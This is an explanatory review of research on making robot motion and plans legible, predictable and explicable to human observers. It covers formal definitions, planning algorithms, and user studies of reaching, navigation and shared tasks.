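Researchers have used the same words for different things when describing such plans. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) proposed a taxonomy in which a plan is explicable if it matches how the observer expects the agent to do the task, predictable if the actions so far leave few ways it could continue, and legible if they leave few possible goals.

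One illustration of these properties uses a robot that crosses a grid and can't move backwards. In one scene, the robot might be heading for any of three goals. Its route is legible if it turns towards one of them at once, but not if it keeps all three possible for the first few moves.

In another scene, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight to it. But the robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall, so a detour may be better. The detour is inexplicable to an observer who hasn't thought about the arm. But once the robot has made its first move along the detour, there is only one likely way to finish, so the rest of the plan is predictable.

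A plan can be explicable but at first unpredictable when several routes to a known goal are equally short. The observer would accept any of these routes as sensible, so all are explicable. Suppose there are three, and two of them start with the same move. The observer can identify the third route from the robot's first move, but can't tell the other two apart until its second.

"Predictable" therefore means something different here than in motion planning, where it is closer to the taxonomy's "explicable". The motion-planning formula would give several equally short routes the same top score, even though nobody could say which one the robot would take. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds the term "plan legibility", which concerns an observer's uncertainty about which plan the robot is following towards a goal.

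### A first action that gives away the rest

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, turned this second sense of "predictable" into a number. The t-predictability of a plan is the probability that an observer who knows the starting state S and the goal G can infer all the remaining actions after seeing the first t. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_T,

Pₜ(a) = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ)

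When t is 0, the observer has to guess the whole plan from the goal alone, and the most efficient plan scores highest. This case matches predictability in motion planning.

Fisac and colleagues calculate the probability with noisy rationality. Every way of finishing shares the same first t actions, so their cost cancels, which leaves

Pₜ(a) = exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) / (sum of exp(−β × cost) over all ways of finishing)

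Suppose the robot can start with either the bowl or the candle, at the same cost. After the bowl, there are three reasonable ways to clear the rest of the table, with costs of 4, 5 and 6, and the others cost so much that their probabilities are negligible. At β = 1, the lowest-cost way has a probability of e^−4 / (e^−4 + e^−5 + e^−6), or 0.67. After the candle, there are only two reasonable ways, with costs of 5 and 8, and the lower-cost one has a probability of 0.95. Starting with the candle makes the plan much easier to anticipate but adds one unit of cost.

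In the earlier calculation with two bottles, acting on a forecast helped on average only if the forecast was more than 75 percent likely to be correct. With the same gains and losses, the partner should wait after the bowl. After the candle, the partner can act at once and save 1.6 seconds on average, so the pair saves time overall if a unit of cost takes the robot less than 1.6 seconds.

The benefit also depends on how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. When the observer expects high efficiency (β = 3), the most efficient way of finishing already has a probability of 95 percent after the bowl, so the candle adds little. When the observer expects less efficiency (β = 0.5), that probability is 51 percent after the bowl and 82 percent after the candle.

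In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a mobile robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts with target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three remains unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, an observer can be fairly sure it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

### Searching for such a plan

The sum in the formula takes a lot of computation because it covers every way of finishing the task. A robot with five stops left can visit them in 120 orders, and one with 15 stops left in about 1.3 trillion. But an inefficient order adds almost nothing to the sum, so Fisac and colleagues include only the few most efficient ones.

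The method finds the lowest-cost orders of the remaining stops by branch and bound. It splits the possible orders into groups and works out a minimum cost for each group. If that minimum is higher than the costs of the best orders found so far, it discards the group without examining its members. Otherwise, it splits the group again. For n remaining stops, the work grows roughly as n³ × 2ⁿ, which is about 110 million for 15 stops.

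Counting only the two most efficient orders is often enough to find the best plan. In the table example, this raises the score for starting with the bowl from 0.67 to 0.73 and leaves the candle at 0.95, so the planner still chooses the candle. Fisac and colleagues compared this shortcut with the full calculation in 270 random layouts. The two methods chose the same plan in 242 layouts for t = 1 and in 263 for t = 2. When they differed, the shortcut's plan had on average 99 percent of the best possible score, and never less than 89.5 percent.

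### Can people complete the plan?

Fisac and colleagues first tested their plans online with 200 people. Participants watched a robot visit none, one or two of the five or six targets on a screen, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Each person saw three robots, whose planners maximised t-predictability for t = 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

People who had seen no targets made the best predictions for the robot that took the shortest route (t = 0), and people who had seen one did best with the 1-predictable robot. After two targets, they predicted the 2-predictable robot better than the shortest-route robot, but not significantly better than the 1-predictable one. The formula's probabilities also indicated which plans people would find hard to predict. They had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of correct predictions, even though Fisac and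 colleagues had fixed β at 1 beforehand. However, the researchers had picked layouts with large gains according to the formula, so the benefit may be smaller in an ordinary scene.

People liked the 2-predictable robot less than their accuracy in predicting its actions would suggest. After watching two targets, they preferred it to the shortest-route robot but not to the 1-predictable one. One participant complained that it "mostly starts out in the worst way". This happens because the cost of the first t actions cancels in the formula, so the planner does not minimise it. Fisac and colleagues suggest maximising a weighted combination of scores for several values of t.

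Fourteen people then worked with a physical robot that drove to five "power sources" projected on the floor. Each person steered a small remote-controlled robot, which had to reach the third, fourth and fifth sources before the larger robot did. They completed more rounds with the 1-predictable planner than with the shortest-route planner (p < .001) and more often anticipated the order correctly (p < .01). Twelve of the 14 preferred the 1-predictable robot, and their ratings of the collaboration were 0.87 points higher on a seven-point scale. The sample was small, but the test was fairer than the online one because its four layouts included some in which online participants had predicted the shortest-route robot better.

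### Goals the robot never considered

Most definitions of legibility assume that the observer chooses from the same list of goals as the planner. For hand movements, adding "something else" to the list was enough to make a wide swing look suspicious. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar option in a general account and derives explicability, legibility and predictability from it.

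In their account, the observer has one or more explicit models of the robot, each with its own goal, abilities and costs. The observer also allows for an unknown model, which stands for the possibility that all the explicit ones are wrong. It gives every behavior the same small likelihood, as if the robot acted at random. After each action, the observer updates the probabilities of all the models by Bayes' rule. Then

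explicability = 1 − P(unknown model | actions so far)

legibility = P(true goal, under an explicit model | actions so far)

predictability = P(the robot's actual remaining actions | actions so far)

The last probability is an average over the models, weighted by how probable each one now seems. The older definitions follow as special cases. If the observer considers only one explicit model and judges a complete plan, explicability falls as the plan's cost rises above that of the best plan. If the observer gives the unknown model a probability of zero, legibility becomes the version used in motion planning. If the observer also considers only one explicit model, and that model is correct, predictability becomes t-predictability.

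Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches either coffee or mail. It can move down, left and right but never revisits a cell. The table uses hypothetical numbers to compare four routes when the robot's real goal is coffee. The observer initially assigns a probability of 45 percent to coffee, 45 percent to mail and 10 percent to the unknown model. A sensible start towards a goal has a likelihood of 0.3 under that goal, and a long detour has a likelihood of 0.001. The start that suits only coffee has a likelihood of 0.01 under mail, and the detour that makes the mail unreachable has a likelihood of 0. Every route has a likelihood of 0.02 under the unknown model.

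| Start of the route | Explicability | Legibility | Legibility without the unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible for coffee and for mail | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensible for coffee only | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Long detour, equally bad for both | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Long detour that makes the mail unreachable | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Without the unknown model, the last route looks perfectly legible, because coffee is the only goal left. If the observer can also consider that none of the listed goals is right, the same route is mostly evidence that the robot is doing something else. In this account, legibility can never exceed explicability, because the probability of all the explicit models includes the probability of the true goal. The detour that suits neither goal can still be predictable if it leads into a corridor that the robot would follow whatever its goal.

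Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) had already tested this on people in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. They told participants that the robot's goal might be coffee, mail or something else, and showed a plant and a bin on the map. One group of 30 saw the robot go so far out of its way that it could no longer reach the mail, and 27 of them answered that its goal was neither the coffee nor the mail. Another group of 31 saw the expected route to the coffee, and 28 of them named the goal correctly. The result shows that an exaggerated route can fail badly, but not how often people would have such doubts unprompted, because participants were told that other goals were possible.

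A further study found that people's surprise at a robot's route depends on which alternatives the robot passed up. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their surprise at the same kind of detour 8.2 on a map with more good routes and 7.6 on a map with fewer. The difference was barely significant (p = .04), and only 22 people remained in the analysis.

Explicable plans can also mislead. If the robot with the protruding arm squeezes along the wall because its observer expects the straight route, the observer never learns that the arm is a problem. Sreedharan and colleagues compare such behavior to a white lie. They mention a milder option, in which the robot picks, from the plans that are optimal for it, the one closest to what the observer expects.

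### What it costs to plan for an observer

An ordinary planner needs only the robot's current situation. If the office robot is in the corridor, its shortest route to the coffee doesn't depend on how it got there. A planner that takes an observer into account must also track what the observer has seen, because different routes to the same spot leave the observer with different impressions. With four moves available at each step, a robot can produce more than a million histories in ten steps.

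In the most general approach, the robot and the observer would each reason about the other's beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, argue that this is too complex and propose a simpler model, the observer-aware Markov decision process. In this model, the observer only watches, and the robot's reward depends on what the observer currently believes.

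Even the simpler model is hard to solve. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends it to observers who see only part of the scene, and proves that planning a fixed number of steps ahead is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but no known method solves all of them quickly. The paper's program could run for up to an hour on each of several small mazes.

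They also define predictability one step at a time, as *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024) did. At each step, the observer guesses only the robot's next action or position. When actions have uncertain results, this makes more sense than guessing the whole sequence in advance. An observer with an independent 90 percent chance of guessing each of five steps has only a 59 percent chance of guessing all five.

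In one maze, the observer could see the robot in only three cells. If the robot took an ordinary shortest route, an observer who always guessed the most probable next position would have been wrong about 8.4 times per trip. A route planned for predictability reduced this to about 2.5 but raised the travel cost by roughly 30 percent.

Some of the other plans were odd. A robot that maximised legibility kept returning to the leftmost visible cell on its way to a goal on the left, because each appearance there strengthened the simulated observer's belief that it was heading for that goal. A real person might have thought it was stuck. Another robot, rewarded only for predictable actions, stayed out of sight and repeated "down" forever. The observer guessed "down" correctly every time, but the robot did not reach its goal until Lepers and colleagues added a penalty for travel.

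Several methods reduce the computation. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) gives approximate algorithms with guarantees, including one that focuses on the most promising states. The framework in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) scores each action by how well it reveals the goal in the current state, ignoring the history. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* trains an agent, without an observer model, to earn reward while keeping the randomness of its trajectories low. Someone who has watched such an agent often should find it easier to predict, but a newcomer may still find its behavior strange.

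Another shortcut is to generate many plans with existing software and choose among them. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) generated up to 200 plans for the true goal in each problem and picked the one that best distinguished this goal from the alternatives, with or without a penalty for length. The table gives results for four of their nine problem types, as multiples of the optimal plan's legibility and length.

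| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

How much longer a plan must be to become legible depends on the task. In the ferry problems, a modest detour made plans much more legible, but in the grid problems even a plan a third longer was barely more legible. The longest plans contained loops of actions that kept raising the score, much like the hand path that kept bulging outwards when nothing limited its inefficiency. Persiani and Hellström had no human observers, but given how people reacted to the office robot's detour, a plan six times as long as necessary might well convince observers that the robot had some other purpose.

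A robot can also avoid a detour by saying what it will do, just as some language-model agents show a plan before starting. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein) presents a single planner that can influence the observer's belief through actions or messages.

### Learning what people expect

All these planners need an observer model, and many assume that the observer knows the robot's abilities and expects efficient behavior. Researchers can instead learn the model from people. Chakraborti and colleagues describe work in which people label each of a robot's actions with the task it seems to serve. The planner then prefers plans whose actions people would find easy to label. Other researchers collect feedback on whole plans and learn how it depends on the distance between a plan and the one people expected.

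Chakraborti and colleagues see problems with both the labels and the data. A person may understand what every action is for and still not have expected the plan. If the robot carries the plates out one at a time, each trip obviously serves to clear the table, but most people would have expected it to carry a stack. Feedback from a crowd may also be a poor guide to the individual working with the robot, since people's ideas of how to do a task differ so much.

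*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as substitutes for human judges of robot behavior. In one answer, GPT-4 judged a plan inexplicable because the robot could take several routes, which is a reason to call the plan unpredictable instead. People rated the reasoning 4.35 out of 5 on average, so human raters may also miss this confusion.

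## How an observer's expectations, viewpoint and experience change the result

To make a robot's behavior legible, a designer has to make assumptions about the person watching. In the worked examples so far, the assumed observer sees the whole scene, considers only the listed goals, expects short paths, and learns nothing from one reach to the next. A person at the table may differ from that observer in all four respects.

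Some methods copy recordings of human movement instead of explicitly modelling the observer. These methods still rely on people interpreting a robot's arm as they would a human one, but the five people who explained how they expected the robot HERB to reach for an object did not agree with each other.

### A swing that is hard to see from the side

When the robot swings its hand out towards the right-hand bottle, someone across the table sees the swing clearly. Someone beside the robot may barely notice it, because they are looking along the line of the swing.

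*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) accounts for the observer's viewpoint by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees. The planner then applies the usual cost function and Bayes' rule to that image.

In the earlier worked example, the bent path raised the probability of the true goal to 65 percent. To an observer on the robot's left, looking from 9 degrees above the horizontal, the two goals appear to almost coincide, and the same path gives barely 50 percent (ignoring perspective). The further goal looks slightly higher in the image, so lifting the hand works better than moving it sideways, but lifting it by a whole unit on the straight path still gives only 53 percent.

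Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their planner's paths online against paths of equal cost and duration designed for an observer who sees everything. When participants viewed a dot from that low angle, the path designed for their viewpoint was more legible (196 responses, p = .040). Near the end of that path, the dot had to come down again, and several people thought it was changing goals.

The effect was clearer with a simulated robot arm seen from two other angles (278 responses, p < .001). People identified the goal 44 percent of the time when the path suited their viewpoint and 20 percent when it didn't. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, both rates were below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's path may not be enough from some angles, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as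 well.

Most ways of scoring legibility ignore the viewpoint. For *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed the goal, but only two of the ten scoring methods took it into account. In a larger test, 640 people watched filmed reaches, and the scores typically correlated only at about 0.5 with people's success at guessing the goal. Some correlations were negative because those methods penalised length, while people guessed better the more of a reach they had seen.

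### Hidden stretches and several observers

A stack of dishes might hide the robot's hand for part of its reach. The observer then knows how much time has passed but not where the hand is, so Nikolaidis and colleagues average over the places it could be. The hand's motion behind the dishes can't affect the observer's inference, so their planner moves the hand almost straight through the hidden stretch and exaggerates its motion more where the observer can see it.

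An experiment tested this with a dot that crossed a hidden area containing a small window. The path through the window was more legible than one that missed it (94 responses, p = .010). The difference nearly disappeared once the dot had left the hidden area, as the model predicted.

Other planners are designed to keep the robot in view. *Legibot* (2024) penalizes paths that take a delivery robot out of its customer's sight. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, by Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, does something similar for robot waiters.

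A path planned to be legible can be worse than an ordinary one if the planner ignores the observer's field of view. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) calculated an example in which the observer sees only one part of the scene. The path that would be most legible to an observer who could see the whole scene bypassed that part and scored 0.333, while a straight path scored 0.440. Planning with the field of view taken into account raised the score to only 0.452, because staying in view meant moving towards the wrong goals.

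One movement may not suit every observer. A person across the table needs a sideways swing, while a person beside the robot needs the hand to rise. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes a method by Faria and others for finding the movement that works best for the whole group.

Which path is best depends on what the observers have to do. For example, one path might leave one observer 90 percent sure of the goal and the other 50 percent sure, while a second path leaves both 68 percent sure. If each observer needs to be more than 75 percent sure before acting early, as in the earlier bottle calculation, the first path helps one of them and the second, fairer path helps neither.

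The compromise is harder still when the robot is meant to inform one observer and mislead another. In one of Yammanuru and colleagues' examples, both observers could see the same stretch of the path. Giving even a low priority to misleading the second observer reduced the first observer's legibility score to 0.390, compared with 0.431 on a straight path.

### Learning how people infer goals

A designer can learn what people expect, instead of assuming it, by showing them parts of many movements, asking them to guess the goal, and training a model on the guesses. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) presents a neural network for this purpose. The network rates how strongly each position of the hand suggests a given goal, adds up these ratings along the path, and turns the totals into a probability for each goal. Because it rates each goal separately, it also works in scenes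 with more or fewer goals than the training scenes had.

So far, however, SLOT-V has been trained only on scores from existing formulas, not on people's guesses. It reproduced four such formulas with 88 to 100 percent accuracy in new tests, which shows that the network is flexible enough to learn them, but not that it can learn what people actually infer.

SLOT-V needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80 percent accuracy. The study with 640 people collected about 80 guesses for each clip. At that rate, 10,000 examples would take 800,000 guesses, although a network could probably learn from fewer guesses per example.

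Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, started from human movement. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles standing 5 centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter ignored them. In the other, the experimenter watched while the participants tried to show through movement alone which bottle they were reaching for.

When people were trying to communicate, their reach took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and their hand was fully open after 59 percent of the reach instead of 71 percent. They also changed their grip in 103 of 224 comparisons, for example by taking the further bottle from the top. They rarely exaggerated the path visibly on video, and only when one bottle partly blocked the other.

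The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated arm, alone and in combination, and asked 30 people to stop each video once they knew the target. The score was the share of the video that had played before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. Reaches without any cue scored 0.533. Exaggeration alone scored worse, at 0.629, while all four cues together scored best, at 0.444.

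A slower reach with a different grip scored 0.460, almost as well as all four cues together. But the score divides the time of the guess by the length of the video, so a slower reach gets a better score even if people need the same number of seconds to recognise the target. Changing the grip doesn't have this problem, and it had the largest effect of the four cues.

### Curved or straight?

Exaggeration had also worked less well than hoped in an earlier study with a physical robot. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (Zhao, Shome and colleagues, 2016), 30 people faced a Baxter robot across a row of 15 cups, ten of which were possible targets. As the arm moved, people turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was reaching for.

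People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand moved straight towards it with the fingers pointing at it. A curved path with the fingers pointing at the cup came second. The path that required the least movement of the robot's joints was generally the worst, especially early on.

This is weaker evidence against curves than the ranking suggests, because none of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons found a statistically significant difference between the straight and curved pointing paths. The evidence for pointing is stronger. When the hand followed the same straight path but pointed down at the table, people took significantly longer to settle on the right cup. Dragan and colleagues could not have found this effect in their comparison of paths, because they deliberately kept HERB's fingers the same.

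Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor result for curves to the number of cups. Adding a third goal to the worked example gives a numerical version of the earlier case of three bottles in a row. The third goal is at (3, 4), which puts the true goal, at (1, 4), in the middle. The observer considers all three equally likely.

| Probability after the hand has risen one unit | Straight path | Bent path |
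|---|---|---|
| Left goal | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| True goal, in the middle | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Right goal | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The swing now makes a wrong goal, the one on the right, the most probable. This result therefore doesn't contradict Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which would favour the straight path if it included all the goals.

Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the viewpoint made exaggeration fail in their experiment, because people watched on a flat screen and the arm always exaggerated its movement horizontally, even when one bottle stood behind the other. They also modelled the path on one participant's reach, so a planner that allowed for the viewpoint might have done better. The number of goals can't explain the failure, since there were only two bottles.

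The robot's shape may matter too. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several kinds of motion and found that their relative merits depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. Kebüde and colleagues summarise the results as showing that simple and straight motions can be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot is. These studies give no reason to prefer curves in general. A designer has to consider the other objects, where the observer sits and what the hand can do.

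### What people learn by watching

People's expectations also change as they see more of a robot's motion. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed 25 people 13 videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after watching the videos, participants imagined how HERB would reach in six situations, then picked which of three movements was closest to what they had expected, or answered "none".

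The share of people who picked HERB's real movement rose from 62 to 77 percent (p = .0035). Accuracy was highest, at 84 percent, for situations that had appeared in the videos. It did not improve for two bottle positions that the videos had left out.

People learned less well when the researchers made HERB move unlike a person, using its shoulder more and its wrist less. Accuracy among another 24 people rose only from 34 to 48 percent. When HERB's more natural movement was also an option, more people chose it than the movement they had just watched 13 times.

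Accuracy was no higher after 21 example videos than after 13, and it was lower after 29. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people may have stopped remembering particular cases and formed a general but less accurate idea, though the drop might also be due to chance. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) offers another possible reason, that people saw only repetition, and argues that learners also need contrasting examples, such as movements the robot would not make.

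Familiarity also made people bolder. Sixteen people stood as close to the real HERB as they thought was safe. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and half of them were now too close.

None of this directly tests whether legible motion becomes predictable with exposure, since neither of HERB's movements was designed to reveal a goal. Zhao and colleagues come closer by showing participants the same 50 movements three times. Participants recognised the target sooner with practice, including on the curved paths. Recognition improved most for the path with the least joint movement, but it remained slower than for the straight pointing path. Faster recognition of the target doesn't necessarily mean that participants knew beforehand how the arm would move.

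Legible motion may be harder to learn than ordinary motion because its shape depends on the surrounding objects. A person who has seen the hand swing right to show that it isn't reaching for a bottle on the left would have to realise that it will swing left when that bottle is on the right. Once they know this rule, a smaller swing might be enough to show the goal. Repetition can also make it harder for a robot to conceal its goal because, as Yammanuru and colleagues point out, observers may learn to recognise a deceptive movement.

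Longer studies have so far looked more at how robots learn about people than at how people learn about robots. For *AToM* (2025), ten people who had never met the robot walked through a doorway 20 times while it tried to predict who would go first. One participant always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot moved more efficiently when people were consistent, but the study did not measure how well people could predict the robot. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still calls for repeated studies that measure predictability and surprise.

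### Noticing that the observer model is wrong

A robot could check its observer model by comparing the model's predictions with what people do. If the model gives a 90 percent chance that a person knows the robot's goal by a certain moment, the person should rarely reach for the same bottle after that moment. If the model is right, three or more such mistakes in ten reaches would happen about 7 percent of the time, so they are only weak evidence against it. Five or more would happen about once in 600 sets of ten.

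Finding the faulty assumption can take much longer. At the bend in the two-goal example, people who see the whole scene should guess correctly 65 percent of the time, and people at the side about 50 percent. Even if people do see the whole scene, the robot would need about 65 guesses on average before the evidence favoured that assumption by 20 to 1. A camera that shows where the person is sitting would settle the question immediately, but it can't show what movement the person expects, or whether a distracted pedestrian, as studied in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), has noticed the signal.

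Another option is the live-feedback method by Busch and others, which rewards the robot for movements that lead people to a correct guess early. It works without identifying why a movement failed. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* describes the method as promising for repeated interaction but does not test it in that setting.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that, until the robot has enough evidence, it move more predictably as uncertainty grows and give additional cues to clarify its next action. At the table, the robot could reach straight for the bottle with its fingers pointing at it, since that depends less on knowing which other bottles the person has in mind.

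## Tests of legible motion in shared tasks

In most of the experiments described so far, people watched a robot and guessed its goal. A partner in a shared task also has to act on the guess, often while doing something else. Learning the goal earlier helps only if the partner uses the extra time.

Several groups have tested legible motion in tasks that people and robots do together. People often worked out the robot's goal sooner and usually rated the collaboration more highly. There is much less evidence that they finished the task sooner.

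### What the experiments measure

Coordination time runs from the start of the robot's action until the partner correctly infers what to do in response. Total task time runs until the task, or the person's part of it, is complete. Concurrent motion is how long both partners are moving at the same time. Rated fluency is how smoothly people say the team worked together. Some researchers also record how long each partner is idle and the delay between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next.

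*Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on which measures are best, and that total task time is not enough by itself. A simple model shows why. Suppose the robot needs r seconds for its part of a task, the coordination time is c, and the person then needs h seconds for their own part. The pair finishes after

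max(r, c + h)

seconds. If the robot needs 12 seconds and the person needs 6, cutting the coordination time from 3 seconds to 2 lets the person finish after 8 seconds instead of 9, but the pair still takes 12. If the person needed 11 seconds, the same cut would shorten the whole task from 14 seconds to 13. Legible motion could also slow the pair down, if the detour made r longer.

Ratings of fluency depend only weakly on timing. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, showed people videos of a person and a robot sharing a workspace, with about 50 viewers for each measure of timing. Most ratings hardly changed when the timing did. The clearest exception was that viewers agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently together when the share of time in which both partners were active rose from 28 to 49 percent. Their answers were about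 18 times more probable if the difference between the videos affected ratings than if it didn't. But these viewers were rating other people's teamwork, and someone who has to wait for a robot may feel the delay more strongly.

### Preparing tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues compared functional, predictable and legible motion in a pretend café. A two-armed robot fetched a coloured cup for each tea order while a participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. To collect the right ingredients, the participant had to know which cup the robot was reaching for.

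Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they could work out the second and fourth cups by elimination. For the first order, the front cups were far apart, so even a straight reach soon made the robot's target clear. The third order was the main test, because the back cups were close together and further from the robot.

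Eighteen people did a practice round with predictable motion and then one round with each type of motion, in varying order. The researchers told them only that they were testing three "programs", so that nobody would look specifically for differences in movement.

In the third order, coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were quicker. People took longest with functional motion (p < .0001 compared with predictable motion). In the first order, where the goal was clear anyway, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

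The result for functional motion is a worst case. The functional planner tries random arm positions and connects the ones that avoid collisions, so it can produce a different path each time. Dragan and colleagues generated a small set of paths for each reach and chose the one with the lowest legibility score. Some of these paths seemed to lead to the wrong cup until the very end, and one participant said the robot had "tricked me". The experiment shows how much a misleading path can disrupt a partner, but a typical functional path might do less harm. This choice of paths doesn't affect the comparison between legible and predictable motion.

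### Why earlier understanding saved little time

Total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27). Video recordings suggest that this was partly because some people identified the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check. They therefore took slightly longer to gather the ingredients and lost part of the time they had gained.

Legible motion probably still saved a little time, because 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with it. If the type of motion made no difference, at least 15 would finish sooner with legible motion by luck in only about one in 265 experiments. The reported F(2, 51) has the degrees of freedom of a test that treats the 54 rounds as if each were done by a different person. Such a test can easily miss a small saving that most participants share.

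Even so, the tea would not have been ready any earlier. The researchers stopped the clock when the last ingredient reached the tray, and the robot generally needed longer than that to bring its cup (r > c + h in the model above). This also made concurrent motion uninformative, since the robot was moving the whole time the person was working.

Dragan and colleagues also gave every path the same duration, which made the coordination times comparable. But a legible path is longer, so the robot had to move faster along it. The experiment therefore can't show how much longer the legible path would take for a robot already moving at its top speed.

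Legible motion should help a pair finish sooner when the robot would otherwise have to wait for its partner. *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, the paper by Busch and others mentioned earlier, provides some evidence for this. A robot reached for a coloured button, and a person had to press a button of the same colour as soon as they felt sure of the robot's target. The robot learned from live human feedback, with rewards for fast and successful joint completion. In tests with 30 people, it learned more legible movements, and movements learned with one person were also more legible to others.

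Early information about something other than the goal can also help people. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025), 24 people took a peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. They performed better when they could see earlier what angle they would have to pick it up at.

### When the easier motion seems the more expected one

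After working with the robot, people rated functional motion significantly lower than predictable and legible motion on every scale. They tended to rate legible motion above predictable motion, especially for fluency, but these differences were not significant. When they had to choose, 12 of the 18 people preferred legible motion.

Dragan and colleagues had predicted that people would rate the straight, predictable reach as closer to what they expected. Instead, people tended to rate the legible reach higher, even though they had practised with predictable motion. Some described the legible reach as "direct" or "efficient". Others said, incorrectly, that the predictable reach had started towards the wrong cup.

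People found the legible motion easier to work with and concluded that it was how they would have expected the robot to move, which the researchers call rationalization. To test this explanation, the researchers ran the 16-person online study described earlier, in which most people chose the straight path as closer to what they had imagined. These participants didn't have to infer a goal to complete a task, so they had less reason to favour the legible motion.

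The follow-up fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Its sample was very small, and the order of the questions could explain the difference, because the follow-up's participants imagined the reach before seeing it, whereas the tea makers rated their expectations afterwards.

Dragan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between ratings of predictability and legibility. That figure includes the functional motion, which people rated low on both, so it could be high even if people clearly distinguished between the other two motions. Still, the ratings give researchers a good reason to ask people what they expect before the robot moves.

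### Pouring together and serving three people

Later experiments with different tasks found less consistent benefits. In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues had 18 students empty cups together with a robot. The robot chose one of two bins, and the student had to pour into the same one. When the robot moved legibly, students rated the team as more fluent (p < .05). They also started moving towards a bin sooner, but this difference was only marginally significant (p ≈ .09).

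Many of the students waited to pour at the same time as the robot instead of trying to finish quickly, perhaps because pouring together felt more like teamwork. So when a person starts to move is a poor guide to when they understood. In the tea study, people said the robot's goal aloud, which avoided some of this problem.

In Faria, Silva and colleagues' *“Me and You Together” Movement Impact in Multi-user Collaboration Tasks* (2017), a robot poured water for 33 participants in groups of three. Each participant had to work out whether the robot was heading for their cup, and move the cup out of the way if it wasn't. Participants took a median of 2.63 seconds to realise they were being served with predictable motion and 3.00 seconds with legible motion, but the difference was not significant.

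People recognised that the robot was serving somebody else after 2.66 seconds with predictable motion and 1.59 seconds with legible motion. Faria and colleagues report this difference as non-significant (p = 0.77), but their test statistic (Z = −1.778) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so legible motion may have helped here.

A third version of the robot chose between the two kinds of motion based on where the cups were. It made a wide movement if the target had other cups on only one side and the arm could approach from the free side. It moved directly if other cups closely surrounded the target, or if only one cup was left. People took 1.70 seconds to recognise that this robot was serving them, significantly less than with either kind of motion alone. It caused no mix-ups in 33 movements, while the legible robot caused one and the predictable robot six, but these differences were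 not significant.

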